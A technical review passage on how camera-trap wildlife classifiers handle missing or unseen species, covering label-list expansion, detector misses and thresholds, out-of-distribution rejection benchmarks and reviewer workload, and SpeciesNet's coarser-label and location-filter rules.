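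The original DeepForestVision, a classifier for African forest cameras, had 35 labels, chosen for cameras near the ground under a closed canopy. Projects then began placing cameras at clearings, riverbanks and park edges, where they photographed tree-dwelling monkeys, water birds and livestock. To fill these gaps, *DeepForestVisionV2* expanded the list to 64 labels, including 32 animal classes that the old version did not list separately.

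The old list had labels that the evaluation accepted for 26 of these classes. For example, it accepted "bird" for a crane or a duck, "monkey" for a red-tailed monkey, and "bushpig" for a warthog, although bushpigs and warthogs are different animals. The old model could not get the other six classes right because the list had no equivalent for cattle, dogs, goats, hippopotamuses, otters or sitatungas (a kind of swamp antelope).

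The consequences were clearest at the edge of Kibale National Park in Uganda, where farmers need warning of primates raiding their crops. The test had 96 videos of primates and 50 of goats. The old model had no correct label for goats, so it could not have scored above 66%, and it scored 62%. It mistook goats for primates in 11 of the goat videos, each of which would have raised a false alarm.

After the expansion, accuracy at the park edge rose to 86% and the false alarms disappeared. The number of primate videos that triggered no alarm rose from three to five. The table gives the results for all three habitats. The old model had an easier task because it could label several species "monkey" that the new model had to distinguish.

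| Habitat | Videos | Accuracy, 35 labels | Accuracy, 64 labels | Kinds of animal identified, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest interior | 17,899 | 89% | 89% | 22 and 29 |
| Riverbank | 1,016 | 73% | 72% | 4 and 9 |
| Park edge | 146 | 62% | 86% | Goats added |

The longer list reduced accuracy only slightly, but the new labels aren't necessarily reliable. The newly listed riverbank animals appeared in only 35 videos, and the model's F1 score was 0.53 for the birds and 0.44 for hippopotamuses and otters. In the forest interior, its scores for the new classes were 0.78 to 0.79. The model tended to do worst on classes with few training images. For potto, a small nocturnal primate with 162 training images, it scored 0.49 on a separate validation set.

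All three habitat tests used new videos from a research project in Kibale that had also supplied about two thirds of the training videos. The tests are therefore better evidence about the label list than about how the tool would perform in an unfamiliar forest. Expanding the list requires people to notice that a category is missing and collect images of it. DeepForestVisionV2, for example, learned to recognize goats from more than 21,000 images.

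### Animals the detector misses

If the detector finds no animal in a picture that contains one, the software treats the picture as empty, and the classifier never gives the animal a label or a confidence score. Suppose the detector misses 20% of the pictures of a species absent from the training data, and the classifier flags 70% of the rest as new. The whole system then flags 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of the pictures. A test that used images already cropped to the animal would give a rate of 70%, because it would skip the detector.

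Detectors don't need a list of species, but their performance still varies between collections. Vélez and colleagues found that MegaDetector version 4.1, with a confidence threshold of 0.65, missed 7% of the animal images from Colombia and the Kgalagadi and 22% of those from Asia. Versions 5a and 6 missed only about 2% in Fergus's African comparison, but that comparison used lower thresholds, which also make misses less likely.

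*Streamlining camera trap image workflows with MegaDetector©* (Martin and DeWitt, 2025) tested MegaDetector 5a at different confidence thresholds on 193,226 summer images from ten cameras in Ontario's forests. Animals or people appeared in 12,530 of the images. At the lowest available threshold, 0.005, the model missed 1.4% of these, but staff could discard only 38% of the collection as empty. At a threshold of 0.67, it missed 1,742 occupied images, or 14%.

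Martin and DeWitt recovered most of the animal images the detector had missed by keeping every image taken within 15 minutes of a detection. This works because an animal that triggers a camera usually appears in several frames, and the detector often finds it in at least one. The method cut the misses at the 0.67 threshold from 1,742 to 104, or 0.8% of occupied images, and staff could still discard 83% of the collection.

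The remaining misses varied by label. The detector missed 3.5% of white-tailed deer images and 0.4% of snowshoe hare images, but 32% of the 140 images that staff had labelled "unknown mammal". Staff often used that label for small or partly hidden animals, so most of these were probably difficult images of ordinary species. However, an unfamiliar mammal that nobody could identify would get the same label. The 15-minute rule can't help with an animal that the detector misses in every frame, unless something else passes the camera.

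The Ontario figures don't cover the smallest animals. The cameras targeted medium and large mammals and a few ground-dwelling birds, and the researchers counted 2,120 images of other species, such as rodents and songbirds, as empty. Vélez and colleagues note that MegaDetector 5 had extra training data for rodents, reptiles and small birds, but the Ontario test doesn't measure whether that helped.

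A threshold chosen in one season may not suit another. On a preliminary set of snowy images from different cameras, Martin and DeWitt needed a threshold of 0.16 to match the sensitivity (the share of occupied images detected) that 0.67 had given in summer. A project that kept the summer threshold all year could miss many more animals in winter.

Distant birds on open water were much harder to detect. Sanderson, Haines and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring bird communities on remote freshwater lakes through time-lapse imagery*, placed four cameras around a lake in Haida Gwaii, off the coast of British Columbia. The cameras took a picture every five minutes and whenever something triggered them. People found birds in 2,347 of 142,801 images. At a threshold of 0.1, MegaDetector 4.1 missed 45% of the images with birds and flagged 50,689 without any, so only about one in 40 flagged images had a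 bird. At 0.8, it flagged far fewer empty images but missed 91% of those with birds.

This case is extreme because the birds were often tiny in the frame, waves and reflections kept changing the background, and the detector was an old version. People could confidently identify the species in only about a tenth of the bird images, so a better detector would often have passed the classifier a bird that even an expert couldn't name. The detector did better on images from the motion trigger, but the trigger caught few of the birds.

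A classifier with an "empty" label can also discard animals itself. DeepFaune New England has a "no-species" label for boxes that MegaDetector has drawn around things such as stumps. The label's precision was 0.88, so about one in eight of the test crops that the classifier labeled "no-species" belonged to another category, according to the human labels. All the animals in that test were on the label list. If a project automatically discards "no-species" crops, nobody would review an unlisted animal that the classifier had given that label.

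### Failure rates side by side

The rates in the table below can't be used to rank the tools because they are shares of different things, which the table specifies. A classifier fails when it gives a wrong species label or none, and MegaDetector fails when it finds nothing in an occupied image.

| Tool and study | Test data | Type of change | Failure rate | Unseen species included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
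| MLWIC2, Tabak and colleagues | Four North American collections | New projects and places | 9–64% of images | Not reported separately |
| Three platforms, Vélez and colleagues | Collections from four continents | New places, and an unsuitable list for MLWIC2 outside North America | Over 30% of a species' images missed in most cases | Yes for MLWIC2, but not reported separately |
| DeepFaune-SSA, *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* | Kenya, Namibia, Malawi | New projects and places | 9.9% of images | No |
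| SpeciesNet, same study | Same images | Same | 47% of images, including 32% with a correct coarser label | Not tested |
| YOLOv10x and YOLO26x, same study | Same images | Same | 44% and 45% of images | No |
| DeepFaune New England, Clarfeld and colleagues | Held-out locations in its own projects | New camera locations | 3% of crops | No |
| DeepForestVision, 35 labels, *DeepForestVisionV2* | Park edge in Uganda | New habitat and missing label | 38% of videos | Yes, goats |
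| DeepForestVisionV2, 64 labels, same study | Same videos | New habitat | 14% of videos | No, goats now listed |
| MegaDetector 5a, Martin and DeWitt | Ontario forests in summer | New places | 14% of occupied images at threshold 0.67, or 0.8% with the 15-minute rule | Doesn't name species |
| MegaDetector 4.1, Sanderson and colleagues | Lake in Haida Gwaii | Distant birds, mostly in time-lapse images | 45% of bird images at threshold 0.1, 91% at 0.8 | Doesn't name species |

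## Benchmark tests of methods for rejecting unseen species

Benchmarks for open-set recognition deliberately include unseen species, which tests of released tools rarely do. Researchers train a classifier on some species, then test it on images of those species and of others left out of training.

Most of the methods in these benchmarks are formulas for the confidence score. They use the encoder's features and the logits (one per label), which the trained classifier already computes for every image. A project could therefore add one of these methods to its existing classifier without retraining it.

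### How the methods score an image

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the classifier's top label:

S_softmax = max_c [ exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k) ]

In the earlier example with labels for deer, fox and badger, the deer (logits 6, 1 and 0) scored 0.99 and the unlisted boar (logits 1, 0 and 4) scored 0.94. A threshold of 0.95 would separate these two pictures but would probably also flag many less clear pictures of deer. A common variant, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by the same constant before the softmax. This makes the probabilities less extreme but usually changes the ranking of images very little.

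The energy score takes account of the size of the logits, which softmax ignores:

S_energy = ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

Strictly, the energy is the negative of this number, so familiar images have low energy. The deer scores 6.01 and the boar 4.07. Subtracting 4 from each of the boar's logits leaves its softmax score unchanged but lowers its energy score to 0.07. Some methods use the largest logit instead, which is 6 for the deer and 4 for the boar. Both scores work only if unfamiliar animals produce smaller logits than familiar ones, which isn't guaranteed.

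Distance to class means uses the features instead. For each label c, one averages the features f(x) of N_c known images to get a class mean μ_c, then measures how far a new image is from each mean:

μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ f(x)

d_c = ‖f(x) − μ_c‖

Suppose the deer picture is 0.2 from the deer mean, 0.5 from the fox mean and 1.0 from the badger mean. The boar picture is 0.5 from the deer mean, 1.0 from the fox mean and 0.5 from the badger mean. A rule that flags any image more than 0.3 from its nearest mean accepts the deer and flags the boar.

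Huo and colleagues combine the logits and the distances in an agreement score. They apply softmax to the inverse distances, 1/d_c, to get a second set of probabilities, q, in which the nearest class has the highest value. They then compare q with the classifier's own probabilities, p:

S_agree = [1 − JS(p, q)] × [1 − H(q)/log₂ n] × [1 − H(p)/log₂ n]

Here n is the number of labels and H is the entropy, −Σ p_c log₂ p_c for p and likewise for q. It is 0 when one label has all the probability and log₂ n when every label has an equal share. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

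JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − [H(p) + H(q)]/2

It is 0 when p and q are identical and 1 when they have no label in common. All three factors therefore lie between 0 and 1, and the score is high only if the classifier and the distances both clearly favour the same label. The table shows the calculation for both pictures, with the labels in the order deer, fox, badger.

| Step | Deer (known) | Boar (unknown) |
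|---|---|---|
| Classifier's probabilities, p | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.05, 0.02, 0.94 |
| Distances to class means | 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.0, 0.5 |
| Inverse distances | 5, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 2 |
| Distance probabilities, q | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 |
| 1 − JS(p, q) | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 1 − H(q)/log₂ 3 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| 1 − H(p)/log₂ 3 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Agreement score | 0.70 | 0.04 |

The two pictures' softmax scores differ by only 0.05, while their agreement scores differ by 0.66. The boar's agreement score is low mainly because the boar is equally close to deer and badger, which gives q a high entropy. Disagreement has little effect on the score in this example.

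The method fails if the encoder places the boar's features close to the badgers'. If the boar were 0.2 from the badger mean and 1.0 from the other two means, it would score 0.63, almost as high as the deer. The score also depends on the scale of the features. If every distance is greater than 1, every inverse distance is less than 1, and no label's share of q can be more than about 2.7 times another's. The agreement score is then low for both known and unknown animals, so a threshold that suits one encoder may be useless with another.

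Four other methods appear in the tests below:

- OpenMax estimates how far the most unusual training images of each class lie from the class mean. When a new image lies unusually far out, it lowers the image's logits and moves the difference to an added "unknown" label.
- ViM finds the main directions in which the training features vary and measures how much of a new image's features falls outside them. It turns that remainder into an extra logit, which competes with the real ones.
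- NNGuide adjusts the classifier's confidence according to how close the image's features are to those of the most similar known images.
- PostMax divides the top logit by the overall size of the features, which tends to differ between known and unknown images, and converts the result to a probability with a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values.

### Africa's Big Five and six lookalikes

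In *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise the "Big Five": buffalo, elephant, lion, leopard and rhino. They wanted to help warn villages near African reserves of dangerous animals, and to keep devices that scare animals away from reacting to species such as zebra. For the unknown animals, they used 5,000 images each of impala, zebra, cheetah, giraffe, wildebeest and hippopotamus. They chose most of these species because they resemble the known ones. In some lighting, for example, the patterns of cheetahs and giraffes look like a leopard's, and a wildebeest is shaped roughly like a buffalo.

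The study compared four encoders: those of SpeciesNet, MegaClassifier (an older camera-trap classifier) and BioCLIP (the predecessor of BioCLIP 2), and one pretrained on ImageNet's everyday photographs. Each encoder was frozen, and only a small classifier on top of it was trained. The table shows AUROC for some of the methods. GROOD, like the agreement score, uses both the classifier's outputs and distances to class means.

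| Method | SpeciesNet | MegaClassifier | BioCLIP | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.523 | 0.556 | 0.635 | 0.744 |
| Energy | 0.537 | 0.531 | 0.694 | 0.751 |
| GROOD | 0.544 | 0.597 | 0.693 | 0.824 |
| Class means, yes or no | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.594 | 0.693 |
| Class means, early agreement score | 0.542 | 0.532 | 0.651 | 0.801 |

The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of method. Softmax's AUROC differed by 22 points between the SpeciesNet and ImageNet encoders, whereas GROOD beat softmax by 8 points on the best encoder and 2 on the worst. Even GROOD's AUROC of 0.824 means that it scored a random lookalike as more familiar than a random Big Five animal about 18% of the time.

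The SpeciesNet results probably understate how well that encoder works. Its AUROC ranged from 0.475 to 0.588 across all the methods, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The small classifier trained on its features also failed on known animals, correctly naming only 8.4% of lions and 11.4% of rhinos. Muthivhi and colleagues had converted SpeciesNet's weights to another software format and say they can't guarantee that the conversion was stable, and a faulty conversion would explain both failures.

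The paper's own class-mean method flags an image when the class with the nearest mean differs from the classifier's top label. Its AUROC was only 0.693 with the ImageNet encoder. According to the abstract, it beat the best existing methods on three other measures, but the results table supports this only for AUTC. On the other two, which are based on precision and recall, it beat the methods that use a trained classifier's outputs, but GROOD scored higher on one (0.889 against 0.809) and a method called Center Loss scored higher on the other (0.745 against 0.734).

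The class-mean method led on AUTC at least partly because it gave yes-or-no answers, although it ranked the animals worse than GROOD did. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) introduced AUTC in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* because they doubted that the usual measures match practical needs. AUTC rescales a method's scores to run from 0 to 1, then averages the rates of two errors, flagging a known image and accepting an unknown one, over all thresholds. Lower is better, so methods do better when they put the scores of known and unknown images far apart. A yes-or-no method gives every image a score of exactly 0 or 1, which are as far apart as scores can be. For any such method, AUROC and AUTC add up to 1, as the class-mean method's published figures of 0.693 and 0.306 do, apart from rounding.

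### More species and a newer encoder

In a later, larger test, the same research group (Huo and colleagues) trained one classifier on African animals and one on Swedish animals, both using the frozen BioCLIP 2 encoder. The African classifier has 10 labels, including hippo and wildebeest, which were unknowns in the Big Five study. The Swedish one has 18, including moose, cattle and bird. The researchers tested both on largely the same pool of about 269,000 unknown images, mostly of African animals such as zebras, gazelles, impalas, giraffes and baboons.

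The paper gives AUROC as a percentage. For the agreement score on the Swedish model, its text gives 95.08 but its results table gives 95.35, which is used here. The last column is the difference between the two AUROCs in each row.

| Method | African model | Swedish model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 93.13 | 91.22 | 1.91 |
| Temperature scaling | 93.15 | 91.24 | 1.91 |
| OpenMax | 92.50 | 91.61 | 0.89 |
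| ViM | 93.52 | 94.27 | 0.75 |
| GROOD | 93.01 | 75.08 | 17.93 |
| NNGuide | 92.85 | 97.82 | 4.97 |
| PostMax | 94.21 | 80.62 | 13.59 |
| Agreement score | 93.41 | 95.35 | 1.94 |

On the African model, eight methods scored within two points of one another, and the agreement score beat plain softmax by only 0.28 points. A ninth method, SCALE, did far worse, scoring 60.70 on the African model and 45.76 on the Swedish one.

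On the Swedish model, PostMax, which had been the best on African animals, dropped to 80.62, while NNGuide rose from near the bottom to the top. GROOD, the best method in the Big Five study, came second to last. Huo and colleagues suggest that NNGuide works best when the unknown animals look very different from the known ones, as zebras do from moose, and that the distribution PostMax fits to its training images suits only images similar to them. They did not test either explanation separately.

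Huo and colleagues recommend the agreement score for its consistency. It ranked third by AUROC on the African model and second on the Swedish one. ViM ranked second on the African model and third on the Swedish one, and its AUROC varied less between the two. Softmax's AUROC varied about as little as the agreement score's. The case for the agreement score over these older methods is therefore weaker than Huo and colleagues suggest.

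Methods that reject unknown animals also reject some known ones, and AUROC doesn't show which species are most affected. Before any rejection, the African classifier named 86.4% of buffalo images correctly. With the softmax score and the threshold the researchers applied, that fell to 58.3%, because the system flagged many buffalo as unknown. With the agreement score, it was 78.2%. For the label covering dogs and their relatives, softmax did better than the agreement score, with 93.2% against 85.3%. The Swedish model named 91.1% of wolves correctly before rejection. Afterward, it named 84.8% correctly with the agreement score, 66.9% with softmax, 35.5% with PostMax and none with GROOD. Because two methods with nearly equal AUROC can differ widely in accuracy for a given species, a project focused on one species would benefit from checking that species' figure before adopting a method.

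### Thirty-eight methods on moths

The closest large comparison uses photographs of moths. In *Open-Insect*, Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025) tested 38 methods on classifiers for northeastern North America (2,497 moth species), western Europe (2,603) and Central America (636). Biologists are still discovering many insect species, so unknown animals are certain to appear in this setting.

The benchmark has three kinds of unknown. Local moths live in or just outside the region and represent species that nobody has yet recorded there. Australian moths represent invaders from far away. The non-moths are mostly other insects. The table gives AUROC for local moths and non-moths in each region, and its last row shows a method that needs extra training.

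| Method | Local moths: N. America | Local moths: W. Europe | Local moths: C. America | Non-moths: N. America | Non-moths: W. Europe | Non-moths: C. America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 86.7 | 86.0 | 86.7 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 89.0 |
| Energy | 72.8 | 69.7 | 85.3 | 91.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |
| ViM | 72.5 | 68.6 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 80.5 | 92.5 |
| Energy, fine-tuned on other moths | 87.4 | 84.6 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 91.2 |

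Among methods that don't retrain the classifier, softmax and its close variants performed best on local moths in all three regions. Newer methods often beat softmax by a wide margin on standard benchmarks, where the unknown images show quite different things from the known ones, but that advantage mostly disappeared on moths. The energy score was 14 to 16 points worse than softmax on local moths in the two regions with the most known species. This may be because known but rare moths also produce small logits, which would make them hard to distinguish from unknown species using this score.

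Results also varied between repeated training runs of the same classifier. On North American non-moths, a method based on the nearest training images had an average AUROC of 70.3 with a standard deviation of 35.3, and scored below 50 in some runs. Softmax never varied by more than about one point. The two wildlife studies report a single figure for each method, so methods with similar scores could change rank with another training run.

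Giving the classifier examples of animals outside its label list helped most in Central America, which had the fewest training images. Fine-tuning with the energy score on additional moth images, an approach Miao and colleagues also tried in the field, raised AUROC on local moths there to 90.0. The gain depended on realistic extra images. When Chen and colleagues replaced the additional moths with a general collection of everyday pictures, AUROC fell by nearly five points, to about the level of the energy score without fine-tuning.

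Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUBE*, used the extra moths in another way. They gave each known species c an "exit" logit, e_c, and trained it on the extra moths that most resemble that species. The chance that an animal resembling species c actually belongs to another species is then

exp(e_c) / [exp(z_c) + exp(e_c)]

In the deer, fox and badger example, the badger label would have its own alternative, "looks like a badger but isn't one", and the classifier could assign a boar to it. The full system, which also checks whether the predicted species is taxonomically plausible, had an AUROC of 95.8 on local moths in Central America. A version that adds the photograph's coordinates reached 99.7 on Australian moths, compared with 98.7 without them. That gain may not carry over to real invaders, because a moth photographed in Central America has Central American coordinates wherever its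 species came from.

To check that the scores didn't come from the background, Chen and colleagues hid either the background or the moth in some pictures. Softmax had an AUROC of 80.0 on these pictures unmasked, 76.0 with the background hidden and 46.6 with the moth hidden, so the scores depended mostly on the moth. Camera-trap classifiers may rely more on the background, but neither the Big Five study nor the test by Huo and colleagues includes an equivalent check.

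Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on species that are probably new to science. They collected 197 images of moths from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, covering 133 species missing from the classifier's training data. DNA evidence suggests that nearly 60 of these species have never been described. Methods that did well on the benchmark's local moths tended to do well on these too, which is good evidence that species held out of training can substitute for new ones in tests. However, the images of known species in the comparison came from public photo collections, while those of unknown species came from the researchers' own fieldwork, so a method could get some of its score by detecting the difference in photographic style.

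### Why the scores differ so much

Plain softmax had an AUROC of at most 74.4% in the Big Five study, 86% to 87% on local moths and 93.13% on the African model. The formula was the same each time, so the differences must come from the animals, the encoder and the images.

An unseen species that looks like a known one is harder to reject. In North America and western Europe, softmax scored about eight points lower on local moths than on non-moths with the same classifier. Local moths more often belong to the same genus as a known species. The Big Five study used only lookalikes, while the Swedish model mostly had to tell moose, foxes and birds from African wildlife. Swedish projects are more likely to encounter unlisted deer or mustelids than African species, and the figure of 97.82 for NNGuide gives little indication of how often it would flag those deer or mustelids.

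The best method also depends on how closely the unknown categories resemble the known ones, as Lang (2024) found by varying that resemblance in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*. This finding fits the reversal between PostMax and NNGuide, and it means that a project can't safely choose a method using a benchmark whose unknown categories are very different from the known ones.

A better network can improve rejection more than a better rejection method. Chen and colleagues proposed a simple method, Extended, that trains an additional output with a separate label for each extra moth species. On local moths in Central America, it scored 86.9 with a network trained from scratch and 91.2 with one that started from ImageNet weights. Tan and colleagues ran Extended with a newer type of network, and it scored 95.0. Their own, more elaborate method scored 95.8 with that network, a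 gain of 0.8 points, compared with the 8.1 points that Extended had gained from better networks and training.

The encoder probably also explains much of the difference between the two African studies. In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) compared BioCLIP 2 with the original BioCLIP on five camera-trap datasets, without training either model on them. BioCLIP 2 named 53.9% of the animals correctly and BioCLIP 31.7%. But the African studies also differed in other ways, and nobody has repeated the Big Five test changing only the encoder to BioCLIP 2.

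A classifier may have no label for zebras even though its encoder was trained on thousands of zebra pictures. A benchmark then counts zebras as an unseen species, but the encoder already has features that separate them from horses and antelopes. This makes zebras easier to reject than a species absent from all of the system's training data.

The encoder in the test by Huo and colleagues, BioCLIP 2, was almost certainly trained on species that the test treats as unseen. Gu and colleagues trained it on 214 million images of 952,257 kinds of organism, including about 618,000 camera-trap images. The full collection covers 77.1% of all species listed as threatened, so it very likely includes zebras, giraffes, impalas and baboons. Some of the test images also come from the TreeOfLife collections used to train the BioCLIP models, so the encoder may have been trained on some of the exact pictures.

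The Big Five study has a milder version of the problem. ImageNet's standard 1,000 categories include zebra, cheetah, impala and hippopotamus, four of the six unknowns. They don't include rhinos, the known animal that the ImageNet-based classifier identified least accurately, at 52.9%. Earlier training on the other animals may partly explain why the ImageNet encoder did better than the wildlife encoders.

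These results still apply when a project leaves a well-known animal off its label list, which is common in the field. For example, the old DeepForestVision had no label for goats, but any large encoder's training data will include them. The results are much weaker evidence about a species that is poorly photographed or new to science.

Chen and colleagues controlled for this problem when they compared BioCLIP with ImageNet weights by removing every unknown moth species that appears in BioCLIP's training images. On local moths, softmax then scored 90.2 with BioCLIP and 85.0 with ImageNet, so pretraining on other species seems to help an encoder separate species it has never seen. However, the control covers only the unknown moths. BioCLIP may have trained on many of the known ones, which it also identified more accurately (91.1% against 83.6%).

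Huo and colleagues removed very dark and very bright pictures and kept only those with a single animal. Like Muthivhi and colleagues, they separated training from test images by grouping similar pictures, which removes near-duplicates but doesn't hold out whole camera sites. In both tests, the images of known species may therefore be fairly typical and come from places that also appear in the training data.

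That leaves out the harder part of the problem, which is that a known deer's score may drop below the threshold along with the boar's at a new site. The system would then flag known animals far more often than it did in the benchmark. Measuring this would require testing known species at new cameras and unseen species at familiar ones, and neither African study did both.

### From a benchmark score to a reviewer's workload

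Reviewers can use FPR95 to work out how many flagged images they will have to check to find one new species, but researchers define the term in two ways that give very different workloads.

On the African model, softmax had an FPR95 of 19.22%. If that is the share of unknown images accepted when 95% of known ones are accepted, then in a set of 9,900 images of known species and 100 of unseen species, the system would flag 495 known images and about 81 unknown ones. About one in seven of the flagged images would show an unseen species.

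The alternative is to set the threshold to catch 95% of the unknown images. FPR95 is then the share of known images that the system wrongly flags. At the same FPR95 of 19.22%, the system would flag 95 unknown images and about 1,903 known ones, so about one in 21 flagged images would show an unseen species.

The less favourable reading is probably the right one. Huo and colleagues don't define FPR95, but they took some of their methods from a software library, PyTorch-OOD, and use its names for the measures. In *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, the FPR95 function treats unknown images as the positive class, so it computes the share of known images flagged when 95% of unknown images are flagged. The table applies both readings to the same 10,000 images, using the published FPR95 for three methods.

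| Method and model | FPR95 | Flagged if 95% of known images are accepted | Flagged if 95% of unknown images are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, African | 19.22% | 495 known, 81 unknown (1 in 7) | 1,903 known, 95 unknown (1 in 21) |
| Agreement score, African | 14.85% | 495 known, 85 unknown (1 in 7) | 1,470 known, 95 unknown (1 in 16) |
| NNGuide, Swedish | 8.81% | 495 known, 91 unknown (1 in 6) | 872 known, 95 unknown (1 in 10) |

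If the probable reading is right, a reviewer would check about 430 fewer images with the agreement score than with softmax, even though the two methods have almost the same AUROC. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no project would use, so methods with similar AUROCs can still differ at the threshold a project uses.

The rarity of unseen species affects the workload as much as the rejection method does. This effect is visible in AUPR, which averages precision (here, the share of flagged images that show an unseen species) over thresholds that catch more and more of the unknowns. On the African model, softmax had an AUPR of 96.64, but more than three quarters of the test images were unknown animals, so flagging images at random would have scored about 77.

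The test with moths from Barro Colorado Island is more realistic. It has 197 images of unknown species and 18,163 of known Central American species, so about 1% are unknown. Tan and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 96.1 on this test, better than softmax on the African model, but an AUPR of only 38.8. The best earlier method they tested had an AUPR of 34.4. Even when a method separates known and unknown species very well, most of the images it flags would often show known species.

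A project can reduce false alarms by lowering the threshold, but it will then miss more animals from unseen species. When an identification is uncertain, some tools give the animal a coarser label instead of rejecting it.

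## How field tools use coarser labels and location filters

Wildlife Insights, the online platform that runs SpeciesNet, used to show "No CV result" when no species scored above 65%, and the user had to identify the animal without help. In December 2020 the platform began showing a coarser label instead, such as the animal's genus or family. According to Wildlife Insights (2020), this cut "No CV result" answers by up to 40%. The same update added a location filter, which stops the classifier from suggesting species that don't occur in the project's country. SpeciesNet still uses both the coarser labels and the location filter.

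### SpeciesNet's rules in order

SpeciesNet's label list includes "blank" and some broad groups, such as the cat family, as well as species. Google's documentation describes how the software combines the detector's boxes with the classifier's five top labels. In simplified form, it works through the following rules and stops at the first one that gives an answer:

1. If the detector is highly confident that it has found a person or a vehicle, the software returns that label. If the detector is less confident, the classifier's five labels must include the same answer.
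2. If the classifier gives "blank" a high score and the detector finds almost no sign of an animal, the software returns "blank". If the score for "blank" is above 0.99, the software returns it whatever the detector found.
3. If the top label is a species that the location rules exclude, the software replaces it with a broader group that does occur there.
4. If the top species scores well enough, the software returns its name. Otherwise, it adds up the scores by genus, then family, order, class and kingdom, and returns the first group whose total passes a threshold.
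5. If no group passes but the detector is reasonably confident, the software returns "animal".
6. In all other cases, it returns "unknown".

A MegaDetector script that runs SpeciesNet sets the threshold in rule 4 at 0.65 when the user gives no country. Wildlife Insights announced the same value in 2020.

Google designed the rules mainly to reduce the time people spend reviewing images. According to its documentation, missing an animal can be worse than misidentifying it, and a reliable family-level answer is better than a risky species-level one. None of the rules tests whether a species is missing from the label list. "Unknown" means only that the scores were low, which also happens with a blurred picture of a deer. Rule 2 can even discard an unlisted animal that the detector has found, if the classifier assigns a high enough confidence to "blank" for that crop.

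### An unseen cat under these rules

Suppose a project in India photographs a rusty-spotted cat, a small wild cat missing from the classifier's label list, once at dusk and once in daylight. The scores below are invented. The rusty-spotted cat and the leopard cat belong to the genus *Prionailurus*, while the domestic cat and the jungle cat belong to *Felis*.

| Label or group | Dusk picture | Daylight picture |
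|---|---|---|
| Leopard cat | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Domestic cat | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Jungle cat | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Asian palm civet | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Indian hare | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Total for *Prionailurus* | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Total for *Felis* | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Total for the cat family | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Final label | Cat family | Leopard cat |

In the dusk picture, no species or genus reaches 0.65, but the scores for the three cats add up to 0.76. The software returns "cat family", which is correct even though the species was missing from the classifier's training data. In the daylight picture, the leopard cat passes the threshold, so the software returns that label without adding up the scores. The location filter doesn't remove it, because leopard cats live in India. The clearer picture therefore gets the wrong species label, and with a review threshold of 0.9, nobody would check it.

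Real output follows the same pattern. In *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet*, Sharma and Zhao (2026) ran the tool on 13 pictures from Queensland, taken from records of feral pigs or cats, mostly pigs. It labelled eight of them "wild boar", the same species as the feral pig, including one with a score of only 0.66. It labelled another picture, in which wild boar scored 0.62, as "suidae family", the pig family.

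In two other pictures, the classifier's top guess was an animal that the search had not covered. The rules replaced both wrong species names with broader labels, as Google intended. Large-antlered muntjac, a deer from Southeast Asia, scored 0.21 and became "artiodactyla order", which includes both pigs and deer. Domestic dog scored 0.44 and became "mammal".

Five of the 13 pictures ended up without a species name, although pigs and cats are familiar animals. A coarser label is often due to a poor picture rather than an unfamiliar species.

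### Google's accuracy figures

Birch and Morris report that SpeciesNet finds 99.4% of images containing animals, gives a species-level answer 83% of the time, and is right in 94.5% of those answers. If the 83% refers to images in which the tool found an animal, 10,000 animal images would divide up roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Correct species | 7,800 |
| Wrong species | 450 |
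| Coarser label or no name | 1,690 |
| Animal missed | 60 |

Birch and Morris describe the test set as held-out camera-trap projects. They don't name its species or say whether any were missing from the label list. A species-level answer for an unlisted animal is always wrong, so the 94.5% can't be used to estimate how well the tool handles such animals.

An earlier Wildlife Insights test set had 350,000 images drawn from the platform's training collection, and included only species with more than 100 images and at least five cameras. It therefore contained no species new to the platform and few rare ones. If the current test set was built the same way, the published figures measure performance on well-photographed species.

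Outside tests suggest that the coarser labels protect accuracy in unfamiliar places. In Fergus's African comparison, SpeciesNet gave a species name less often than in Google's test, but about 93% of those names were correct, close to Google's 94.5%. At the unfamiliar sites, the tool's labels mostly became less specific. Some species can still be missing from the results. In *Which camera-trap images to review?*, Tabak (2026) found that SpeciesNet's suggestions missed Canada lynx and nyala, an African antelope.

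### How much accuracy coarser labels add

TropiCam-AI, a classifier for the monkeys, sloths, birds and other tree-dwelling animals of Central and South America, uses the same method with a threshold of 75%. *Introducing TropiCam-AI* (Zampetti, Santini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a black spider monkey that was hard to make out. The tool's species guess was correct but scored 64.3%, and the genus total was also below 75%. The family total reached 83.1%, so the tool returned the family instead of the species.

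Letting the tool fall back on coarser labels was worthwhile on the ordinary test images. Accuracy rose from 90.7% when the tool always gave its most specific label to 95.0% when it could use coarser ones. These images came from the same collections as the training images, but from different sequences.

Part of the gain comes from the scoring, which counts a true coarser label as correct. A tool that labelled every animal "animal" would be 100% accurate. Zampetti and colleagues chose 0.75 to balance accuracy against the share of correct answers at species level, and most answers for most species stayed at that level. The collared titi monkey was an exception. Its recall rose from 0% to 58.6%, but the tool mostly classified it only to order, as a primate, which is of little use to an ecologist counting titi monkeys.

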